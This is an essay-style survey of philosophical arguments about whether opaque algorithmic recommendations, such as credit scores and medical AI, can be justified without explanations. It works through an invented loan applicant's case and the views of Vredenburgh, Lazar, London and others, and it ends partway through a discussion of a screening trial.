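# Can a recommendation that gives no reasons be morally justified?

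## What it means for a recommendation to lack reasons

An algorithmic recommendation is a computer system's proposal for a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner, which a person or institution may accept or reject. Banks, hospitals, courts and child-protection agencies all use such recommendations. Many now come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules that somebody wrote. The resulting model can be accurate even when no one, including its makers, can say how the facts about one applicant led to its output. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether an institution may act on such an output. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often people catch a system's mistakes, and partly because they use words like "reason" and "explain" in different senses.

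### Ana's loan

An invented case helps distinguish the senses. Ana applies for a loan. The lender runs her details through a model built from the histories of earlier borrowers, which puts her chance of repaying at 58%. The lender lends only when this figure is above 60%. A loan officer sees the figure with the word "refuse" next to it and refuses the loan.

The word on the screen is the recommendation. The refusal is the decision, and Ana is the decision-subject, the person it is about. If the officer had lent to her anyway, that would have been an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

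In German consumer credit, the line between recommendation and decision, clear in theory, became so blurred that judges had to rule on it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company disclosed her score, which Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports as 85.96%, and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

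The CJEU disagreed. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that a low one leads to refusal in almost all cases, the score itself counts as such a decision. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the scorer would not have to give one if it had made no decision, and the lender would not have the information to do so.

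Genicot points out that the same score counts as a decision when it goes to a bank with an automatic cut-off, but only as information when it goes to a bank that weighs it among other things. The scorer may not know in advance which kind of bank it is dealing with. This is awkward for lawyers, but it seems to describe accurately what happens, since how far a recommendation determines the outcome depends on what people do with it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, emphasizes the role people give a system. Buijsman opposes uses that leave humans merely checking outputs, but holds that people can still explain a high-stakes decision when an opaque system has only supported it.

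### Opaque to whom?

A system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot see how its inputs led to its output. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning.

The remedies differ, and secrecy ends when the owner chooses to end it, as SCHUFA did in March 2026. According to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, the old score drew on 250 criteria. SCHUFA says the new score uses twelve criteria, ranges from 100 to 999, and is "completely transparent".

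Training, or help from someone who has it, can overcome illiteracy. If the lender printed a simple scoring formula, Ana might not understand it, but a statistician could read it in a minute. Some systems, however, are beyond even experts. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) observes that a person who could in principle understand a system may be unable to in practice, because it has too many connections to inspect, or because its makers retrain it every few weeks and the review is out of date before it is finished. The paper argues that other systems are opaque in principle, meaning that no user or developer is in a position to understand them.

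*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) covers similar ground, classifying opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know what the system does but the institution could find out. It is "standard" when the analysts do not know either, and "deep" when they cannot possibly know. Deep opacity is hard to establish for any real system, because the fact that nobody has understood a system is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody could. Ana's case requires only that nobody at the lender, or at the firm that built the model, can now trace how her details led to the 58% figure. This is assumed from here on, so the lender cannot solve the problem by looking up an existing explanation.

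### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026) describes a man called John who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, John gives blood, knowing that the transfusion service will test it and tell him if he is infected. He could have gone to his doctor for a test, but he could not be bothered.

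A motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to act. John's reason for giving blood was the convenient test. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moved anyone. One familiar normative reason for giving blood is that patients need it, but this played no part in John's thinking. The risk of infecting somebody was a strong consideration against his giving blood, and it did not stop him. John's motive explains why he gave blood, but it does not settle whether he should have.

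A lending model has no motives in John's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separately classifies reasons that explain an action without having guided anyone, and strictly speaking a model's output has only those. Writers on AI, including Babic and colleagues, extend the term "motivating reason" to cover whatever in a system's workings produced its output. This broader use does little harm as long as nobody takes it to imply a mind. It also allows a distinction, for systems that answer moral questions, between moral performance, which is giving morally right answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them right.

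An explanation is an account of how a decision came about, and a justification is an account of why a decision, or the use of a system, is right or acceptable. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, uses "explanation" more broadly, for any information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding of an act, which can include motivating or justifying reasons. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition closer to the one used here: a justification tells people why a decision is good, and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made".

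A complaint about the new SCHUFA score illustrates the difference between transparency and justification. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, reports that a consumer's rating dropped to "good" although, as far as they could see, nothing in their finances had got worse. The consumer called the drop "neither transparent nor justified". Publishing the score's twelve criteria could at best answer the objection about transparency, and would leave open whether the drop was justified. One complaint in a campaigning body's report is no evidence that the score is wrong.

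When people can't tell from the system itself why it produced an output, a separate method such as LIME or SHAP can produce a post hoc explanation, meaning one constructed after the output. A stated reason is faithful if it played the role in the decision that the explanation gives it. Post hoc explanations can sound sensible but give unfaithful reasons.

### What Ana is asking

Ana asks why. Müller remarks that people who ask a company why it rejected their credit application want a justification in terms of reasons, and would not be content with a cause. The officer can offer her at least three things.

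One is which facts in her data affected the score, for example that she changed jobs four months ago and has a high credit card balance. If the model is opaque, even this explanation will be a reconstruction made after the fact.

Another question is why the lender uses this model and this threshold. The officer would justify the model by its reliability, meaning how often it is right across the cases it is used on, and the threshold by a calculation. Suppose a loan that goes bad costs the lender one and a half times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to someone with a chance *p* of repaying then makes money on average when *p* > 1.5 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.6. This calculation includes the lender's gains and losses but leaves out what Ana loses if she is refused.

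*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats setting such a threshold as an ethical decision, because it determines how much risk of a wrong decision the lender will accept. That risk is large in Ana's range. If the model's estimates are accurate, 58 of every 100 applicants with her score would have repaid, and the lender refuses all 100.

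To explain why refusing Ana is right, the officer needs reasons that apply to her and favour refusal. Perhaps a default would leave her worse off than she is now, or the lender owes its depositors some caution. Even a perfect list of what moved the score would not supply these reasons. Whether the model's good record could replace them is one of the main points in dispute.

Ana may also want to act on the refusal, and the information she needs depends on whether she wants recourse or wants to contest the decision. Recourse is what she can change to get a different decision next time, such as by staying in her new job or paying down her card. Contesting is showing that a past decision was wrong so that the lender reverses it. Someone who seeks recourse takes the decision to be correct, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, while someone who contests it suspects that it is wrong. Huang and Grote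 (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse has to depend on things a person can change, whereas the grounds for contesting are often things she cannot, such as her race or age.

A refusal can also be wrong in more than one way by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so in the simplest sense it makes a mistake whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid. Since nobody can observe that in advance, the lender commits itself to a rule. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, it should lend if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *x* is the applicant's true details, *p*(*x*) is the chance of repayment given those details, and *τ* is the threshold. In practice, the lender has only an estimate of *p*, based on the details on file. Suppose Ana's file lists a debt that she cleared last year, and the correct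 figure without it is 63%. Then the refusal broke the lender's own rule. If the file and the 58% are both correct, the refusal followed the rule but may still have turned away someone who would have repaid in full.

### The decision, the policy and the official

Refusing Ana, adopting the model, and doing as the screen suggests are separate acts, and each may need its own justification.

The refusal concerns only her, whereas the policy of using the model with a 60% threshold concerns everyone who applies. Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification" for the policy. They ask whether using a model is defensible across the whole population of people it could be used to decide about. This depends on an epistemic question, whether the model is reliable, and on two moral ones, whether it is fair and whether the institution has the standing to use it. They suggest that an unreliable model will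 almost inevitably fail morally too. Babic and colleagues apply the word more widely, to a pattern of outcomes or to the process behind it, and hold that the balance between the two depends on the context.

A sound policy can still produce some wrong decisions, as the 58 good borrowers show. A lender that tossed coins would have a bad policy, but some of its refusals would be right because those applicants were going to default.

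Whether the loan officer acted well is a separate question, which depends on what the officer could have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Judith Thomson's example of someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence causes a flash that burns the neighbour. Flipping the switch was fine given what this person knew, although given all the facts they ought to have left it alone. Similarly, if no information available to the officer suggested a mistake, refusing Ana could be blameless even though she would have repaid. But if the officer ignored a letter on the desk confirming that Ana starts a permanent job on Monday, that would be poor conduct even if she would have defaulted.

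The officer there failed to use contextual judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular case, including features that no rule or data field covers. Moral questions, such as whether to take a child from its parents, raise a further worry about moral deference. An official defers morally when they adopt a moral view because someone or something else holds it, or appears to, without understanding why it is right.

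### Four views

One view is that institutions owe people reasons, and that a decision nobody can explain to the people it affects wrongs them even when it is accurate. Lazar defends this view for power exercised through computational systems. A second view is that a proven record is enough, so an institution may rely on a well-tested opaque system much as doctors rely on drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A third view, held by Babic and colleagues, is that good normative reasons must justify the decision itself, however the system reached it, and that a reliable system whose decisions meet this standard deserves trust without an explanation. Wood and Rebera supply much of the groundwork for a fourth view, that a person must judge each case because no one can write down in advance, for a machine or a person, everything that might matter in it.

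## The view that people are owed reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers, and officials used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had colleagues among those fired, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh (2021) uses the case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that people have a right to an explanation from institutions that hold this kind of power over them.

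### A right to know the rules

Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right limits what powerful people may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and it must do so better than the alternatives would. The burden must also be tolerable, which for Vredenburgh means that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

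The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's case to decision-makers and to pursue one's aims within an institution's rules. People want to have some say in the rules, to plan around them, and to hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, so he can't show that he is innocent or work out how he might have stayed out of trouble. Vaassen (2022) raises a related worry in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that even reliable systems, if they are opaque, leave people without the explanations they need to shape their lives around their own goals.

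Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. Courts and welfare offices qualify, and so do private bodies that control goods people badly need. Credit is one of these goods wherever people have to borrow to study or buy a home.

One objection is that people can protect themselves with less information than an explanation would give them. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. No employer explained its decision, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a complaint that the companies' use of personality tests was discriminatory. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a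 father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score probably won't know that the employer was treating the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. To challenge the decision, they need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

Vredenburgh has two kinds of explanation in mind, and both refer to the institution's rules. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for having it, or for applying it in the case at hand. People need this to contest a decision or to influence a rule. When the US telecoms regulator consulted the public in 2017 on repealing net neutrality, many people would not have known what to consider if it had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally.

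People can learn from a causal explanation what they would have to do to get the result they want. It covers the causes of the outcome the institution cares about, such as what makes borrowers repay, not how a particular score was produced. Vredenburgh prefers this kind of explanation partly because it discourages gaming. A university that knows only which proxies a ranking uses can rise in the ranking without serving its students any better.

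Neither kind of explanation requires an institution to reveal the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. This makes the right much less demanding than it first appears, but Vredenburgh still faces a dilemma. Explanations simple enough for decision-makers to produce easily may be useless to the people who receive them, but tailoring them to each person would be intolerably expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and providing free experts who help people use it. Caseworkers used to do this job in Indiana's welfare system. After the state ran a pilot to automate eligibility decisions, claimants received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

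To explain how a lender could give a high-level description of a model that nobody understands, Vredenburgh relies on the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of transparency. Run transparency is knowing how a program produced one particular output, structural transparency is knowing how the code produces results, and functional transparency is knowing the general rules that connect inputs to outputs. Ana's lender lacks run transparency because nobody can trace how her details led to the 58%. It might still achieve functional transparency by building a simpler model with explicit rules and testing whether the two models agree on new applicants.

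Suppose the simple rules and the model agree on 95 of every 100 applicants. Ana's lender could then tell her roughly which factors count in an applicant's favour, why they bear on repayment, why the threshold is 60%, and what tends to help people in her position repay. If her file wrongly lists a debt she has cleared, she has a reason to check for it. A free adviser who had seen many of the lender's refusals might notice that it often fails to remove cleared debts. But for the other five applicants, the simple rules give a different verdict from the model's, and an explanation based on them would describe rules that did not decide the case.

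Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will permit only a very abstract and somewhat inaccurate description. For Vredenburgh, the right does not apply when the stakes are low. When they are high, an institution distributing harms or entitlements may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to meet its rules. An institution distributing benefits may give a more abstract account, as long as it leaves everyone equally well placed. Vredenburgh classes credit as an entitlement, so if the lender's simple model matched the opaque one poorly, the lender might have to stop using the opaque one. The case for a personalised explanation would be weaker if Ana could easily go to other lenders that used different models.

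### Explanations for the public

On Vredenburgh's account, Ana is the one with a complaint. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper mentioned above, says the main complaint belongs to the public. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Algorithms concentrate this power in fewer hands. In the past, no single person could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, can do so by telling engineers which idea of fairness to build in.

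According to Lazar, using such power well is not enough to make it permissible unless the good at stake is overwhelming. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures, such as applying public rules consistently, and they must have the right to hold it, which in a democracy comes from the people's authorisation. Lazar argues that neither condition can be met in secret. In one example, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. The stranger is one of the constables, but neither you nor any bystander can find that out, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

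A second example concerns self-determination. Someone makes every decision by consulting a horoscope, and by luck things go well. Lazar thinks this person governs their own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. A community that relies on models which even scientists cannot understand is in a similar position. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a well-tested model, unlike the horoscope, does not succeed by luck. A community could understand that it relies on a model because of the model's good record, without understanding how the model works.

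Lazar also replies to people who value a track record above everything. Patients would reasonably choose a treatment that works over one that somebody can explain. But researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients often have grounds to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same thing. Lazar points out that these conditions are often missing when institutions use algorithms to exercise power. In Ana's case, at least the shared goal is missing, since her lender profits from the threshold that shuts her out.

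Institutions owe the duty to explain mainly to the political community, so they need not explain every decision. They must be able to explain a decision on request, and showing that the whole system meets the standard can be enough. The explanation must suit a reasonably competent citizen. Where openness would defeat the purpose, as with military systems, institutions can explain privately to the public's representatives.

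Both Lazar and Vredenburgh discuss Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that sent welfare claimants automated demands for repayment. It assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly through the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then claimed benefits for the second half, when they earned nothing. Averaging over 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the scheme would treat them as having had an income while on benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning anything more about their own cases. For Lazar, the explanation exposed a rule that the government had no right to apply. The case is good evidence that knowing a rule can help, but Robodebt's rule was simple arithmetic, so the case doesn't support the claim that institutions can extract an equally useful rule from an opaque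 model.

Lazar asks for more than Vredenburgh in some respects. Lazar thinks the public should be able to learn what data trained the model, who authorised its use, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether its decisions are robust. Robustness matters to Ana, who missed the threshold by two percentage points. If another model with an equally good record would have given her 61%, her refusal depended on an engineer's arbitrary choice between the two models.

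Lazar's argument may not give Ana a claim against a private lender. Public bodies act in the community's name, and some companies govern on its behalf, for example by enforcing copyright online. Ordinary firms operate only with the community's permission. They must be able to show that they have it, but Lazar says the procedural standards may not apply to them. Those standards would clearly apply if Ana had sought her loan from a state agency.

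### Reasons that anyone could accept

The tradition of public reason, which owes most to John Rawls, gives a test for which reasons count. Citizens disagree about religion and what makes a good life, so those who exercise power over them should rely on reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies this test to automated decisions. He argues that an institution using an automated system must be able to justify its outputs to the people subject to them, using shared standards of what is right and what counts as good evidence. Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, also derives a demand for explainability from public reason. He answers the objection that human minds are also opaque by pointing to the institutions that make people justify their decisions in public.

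Under Binns's version, Ana could question the threshold. She could accept that a lender must cover its losses but might reject a threshold set without regard to what she loses by being refused. She could also object to the evidence if the model used something, such as her browsing history, that people would reasonably regard as none of a lender's business.

These arguments concern justification, and Lazar doubts that justification is enough. A government might have excellent reasons for a decision but reach it improperly or lack the authority to make it. Lazar adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no good justification. Public reason therefore works better as a standard for judging the reasons an institution gives than as an argument that it must disclose how it decided.

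### Proper consideration

The complaint can also be about what the lender did before it told Ana anything. Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes breaches them. The epistemic duties concern how the decision-maker handles evidence, and the practical duties concern how it weighs what is at stake. A breach counts heavily against using an opaque system, though other considerations may outweigh it.

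A decision-maker can handle evidence badly by being inaccurate, ignoring available evidence, or relying on evidence that it is morally wrong to use. The loan officer who overlooks a letter confirming Ana's permanent job ignores available evidence. With an opaque model, the officer may not know whether evidence was ignored, because nobody can tell whether the score already reflects the job. Ana might also object on practical grounds that a fixed cut-off gave no weight to how badly she needed the loan.

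According to Behrends and colleagues, the wrong lies in how the lender makes the decision, so a well-written letter afterwards does not remove it. The duty they describe is therefore not quite a duty to give reasons, because a lender could fulfil it by considering Ana's application with great care and telling her nothing.

The four arguments therefore support different demands:

| Ground | What the institution must provide | To whom | When |
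|---|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy | The rule, the reasons for it and for applying it, and what tends to cause the outcomes it rewards | Decision-subjects, with free expert help | Before decisions, for planning and for influencing the rules; afterwards, for contesting |
| Legitimate power | An account of the procedures, data, robustness and authorisation | The political community or its representatives | On request, usually about the whole system |
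| Public reason | Reasons that all reasonable people could accept | Decision-subjects | When the institution accounts for its outputs |
| Due consideration | A proper weighing of the evidence and of what is at stake | Decision-subjects | While making the decision |

Of these arguments, Vredenburgh's would most clearly have helped Ana before she applied. If the lender had published its rule, she might have waited until she had been in her new job longer.

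### Can a machine have reasons to give?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that people have good motives for wanting explanations, but argues that automated systems often cannot satisfy them. In Taylor's example, a lender turns down a mortgage application and says that the deciding factor was the applicant's lack of a long-term loan history. The applicant may still wonder why that mattered. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may merely correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for lending and could entrench inequality. To find out, the applicant needs the reason behind the factor, and Taylor doubts that asking a machine for that reason makes any more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on you.

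*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), published in *Minds and Machines*, supports Taylor on this point. It argues that a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that neither opaque models nor the methods designed to explain them meet this condition. It recommends treating the output of those methods as causal explanations, and warns that users who mistake them for reasons may rely on them too much.

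This objection is serious for anyone who wants the model's own reasons, but it is much weaker against Vredenburgh, who asks for the institution's reasons. Taylor considers whether a company's reasons could substitute for the system's, and answers that companies usually hide those too. But a company can disclose its reasons, and a right to explanation would be a way to make it do so.

The case is harder when the lender let the training process pick the factors and so has no view about why loan history matters. Its staff can still check whether loan history predicts repayment among applicants of similar wealth. If it does not, the lender has learned that it is partly selecting for wealth, and must either defend this or stop. The reason it then gives the applicant will be one that its staff have examined and are prepared to defend, which is what the applicant wanted.

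Taylor also points out that the right would be radical because it would subject companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced, so the argument for it has to be very strong. Vredenburgh replies that the burden must be tolerable because many legal systems already require employers and public agencies to give reasons. That is reasonable evidence about the burden of explaining human decisions. Vredenburgh also claims that explaining an algorithm is even less burdensome, but this depends on the quality of the available techniques, and an easy explanation would be of little use if it misdescribed the model.

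Taylor would rather evaluate outcomes. On this view, consistently favouring the rich is enough to condemn a system, however it works internally. An audit of outcomes could show that Ana's lender refuses too many people who have recently changed jobs, without each of them having to complain. But Ana would not learn from it that her file lists a debt she has paid. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the purposes people want explanations for, and it seems least suited to finding individual mistakes.

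### Is a right the best way to get what people need?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

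The objection that a right to reasons is impossible to satisfy is correct if Ana wants to know exactly how her details produced 58%. Whether the right would be superfluous depends on what other remedies she has. If the lender let her inspect her file and have a person reconsider her application, she could correct the record of her cleared debt without learning anything about the model. For simple errors in the data, that may be better than a right to reasons.

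The argument from rarity is less convincing. Most people who appeal against a conviction may be guilty, but courts cannot offer appeals only to the innocent, because nobody knows beforehand who they are. Similarly, Ana cannot tell whether hers is one of the rare cases until she has some idea of why the lender refused her. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that a right to appeal, unlike a right to explanation, is worth the burden it imposes. That would depend on the benefits and burdens of each right, not only on how rare the cases are.

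In a recent paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz make a more specific argument against Vredenburgh. They argue that explanations are useful for self-advocacy only if they are true and someone can check them independently. In some settings, however, decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go and cannot set their criteria in advance. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring true and checkable explanations in these settings makes decisions less accurate, whether a person or an AI system makes them. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanations, although legality, fairness and trust can justify detailed explanations in particular cases.

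How far this affects Ana depends on how one describes lending. The lender decided in advance that it wanted borrowers who repay, but it relied on the model to find which facts predict repayment. The argument better fits hiring for a senior creative job, where even the aim may be vague at the start. The size of any loss in accuracy is also uncertain. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between a system's explainability and its accuracy.

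### Are automated decisions special?

Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, hold that people have a general moral right to an explanation when a choice they do not understand significantly affects their core deliberative agency, roughly their capacity to think through and direct their own lives. This right covers decisions by doctors and officials as well as automated ones, and Jongepier and Keymolen deny that there is any special reason to demand explanations from machines.

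This is a criticism of campaigns that single out algorithms, but Vredenburgh can accept it. Josef K. faced a human bureaucracy, and Vredenburgh explicitly applies the argument to any institution whose fairness depends on self-advocacy. Karlan and Kugelberg use a similar comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. They say defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy, and that nothing warrants the difference. So even if we treat people and machines alike, we still have to decide whether to ask more of human institutions or less of automated ones. Lazar's point about concentration is a reason to be stricter with widely used systems, because one design choice can affect applicants everywhere.

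Everyone in this debate needs some limit on the demand for reasons, whoever makes the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives two examples. A driver caught on camera running a red light needs only a short description of what happened. Someone applying online for a sport fishing licence has too little at stake to need a full explanation, as long as they can appeal to a person within a reasonable time. Ana's loan refusal differs from both cases because no video can settle whether she would have repaid, and the loan may matter a great deal to her.

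### The version that holds up best

The most defensible version of this view is Vredenburgh's, provided it requires the lender to explain both its rule and how the rule applied to Ana. Dishaw (2025) takes up reasons for particular decisions. Buijsman explains why such reasons matter in discussing proposals to publish a system's goals, performance and biases but not its inner workings. That information helps people object to the system as a whole, but gives them little help with a mistake in one decision, and an acceptable system can still make mistakes. Vredenburgh's normative explanations can fill this gap because they include the reasons why applying the rule was appropriate. The lender would have to tell Ana which facts it relied on and why it thinks they count against lending to her.

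This version copes well with the objections because it requires reasons from people at the institution, who are able to have them. It does not require anyone to trace a calculation that nobody can follow, and it already excludes trivial decisions. Lazar's argument also survives Taylor's criticism, since much of what Lazar wants to know concerns procedures and authorisation. However, the argument does little for someone refused by an ordinary private lender. The duty of consideration covers a wrong that Vredenburgh's right could fail to cover, so the two are better combined.

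The view is weakest when the stakes are high and no simple description of the model is accurate enough to use. Vredenburgh would then forbid using an opaque procedure to distribute entitlements, while acknowledging that complex and accurate algorithms can help distribute benefits fairly. If Ana's lender went back to a cruder model, it could explain its refusals, but it might refuse more people who would have repaid. Those people would also have a complaint, and an explanation of the cruder rule would not get them a loan.

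## The view that a proven record is enough

People who think a proven record is enough require only that careful testing has shown an opaque system to do better than the available alternatives. They give great weight to the loans that applicants would miss out on if lenders used a cruder model. Their main argument comes from medicine, where mistakes can kill patients.

### Treatments nobody could explain

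The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. He argues that people wrongly expect medicine to offer the kind of explanation a structural engineer can give for why a bridge will hold a given load. Engineers know most of the causes that matter, but knowledge of causes in medicine is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

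Meanwhile, plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers stopped one trial early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not.

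London concludes that testing matters more than explanation when little is known about causes. Regulators should restrict an opaque system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Hospitals should adopt it only after a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, has compared it with ordinary care, and audits should continue afterwards. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

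The history shows that doctors can be justified in using a treatment they can't explain, and that a plausible explanation is no substitute for a trial. But explanations are still useful after a trial has succeeded, because a doctor who knows how a drug works is more likely to foresee which patients it will harm.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of prejudice by pointing out that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one. This preference can matter even to someone who cares only about errors. Suppose doctors working alone err in 12% of cases, a readable system in 8% and an opaque one in 5%. If doctors always follow the readable system but follow the opaque one only half the time, and otherwise rely on their own judgement, they will err in about 8.5% of cases with the opaque system and 8% with the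 readable one. London's prospective trials could detect this effect if they test the system together with the people who use it.

### When a process deserves belief

A model can build up a good record by luck. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to distinguish luck from reliability. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results when a reliable process produces them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose two programs have each answered ten yes-or-no questions correctly, one because it is reliable and the other by guessing. The reliable program will probably get the next question right, but the guesser has only a 50% chance. Their records are identical, so people need other evidence to tell the programs apart.

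Durán and Jongsma list several kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data. They can run robustness tests to check whether a result is just an artefact of how they built the model. They can also look at how earlier implementations succeeded or failed, and ask experts in the field to judge the results. If dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses, does well on all of these, medical staff may believe that its recommended dose is correct without tracing the calculation.

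Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program that explains the first could take the place of a proven record, because someone would have to show that the explaining program was trustworthy. It might ignore variables that mattered and still produce a convincing chart. They accept that transparency can strengthen the case for a system's reliability when other evidence also supports it.

The theory doesn't specify how reliable a system has to be. Being right "most of the time" would be too weak a standard for chemotherapy doses, and how much stricter the standard should be depends on how bad the mistakes are. Durán and Jongsma also limit their conclusion to belief. If a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both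 groups believe the system and are trying to be safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

### Trusting a system as people trust an expert

Patients can reasonably defer to a specialist, even though few could follow the specialist's full reasoning without years of training. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, proposes this relationship as a guide for using opaque systems. The paper adapts conditions from the philosopher John Hardwig, who asked when a layperson may rationally defer to an expert. An institution may consider an opaque model for a high-stakes task if neither people nor transparent models have done the task at the scale required, if no transparent model could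 in practice do it as well, and if nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The expected benefits must also outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone.

These conditions are strict. Ana's lender might fail the first one, because loan officers and simple scoring formulas assessed borrowers long before machine learning. Ross accepts that the framework would rule out many opaque systems already in use.

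Patients can rely on doctors they don't understand partly because licensing bodies check doctors' competence and can strike them off. Several organisations are developing standards that might do something similar for AI, but none has the long history that makes medical licensing credible. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs, which are passes through its training data, instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because repeated passes through the same old records provide no evidence about next year's patients.

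Ross's other suggestion, to build several independent models and see whether they agree, is more promising. If three models each err in 5% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. But independence is hard to get. If Ana's credit file still lists the debt she has cleared, three models that all use the file could wrongly agree on a refusal for the same reason.

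### A trial and a simulation

Breast screening provides some of the best current evidence of the kind this view requires. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot suspicious areas.

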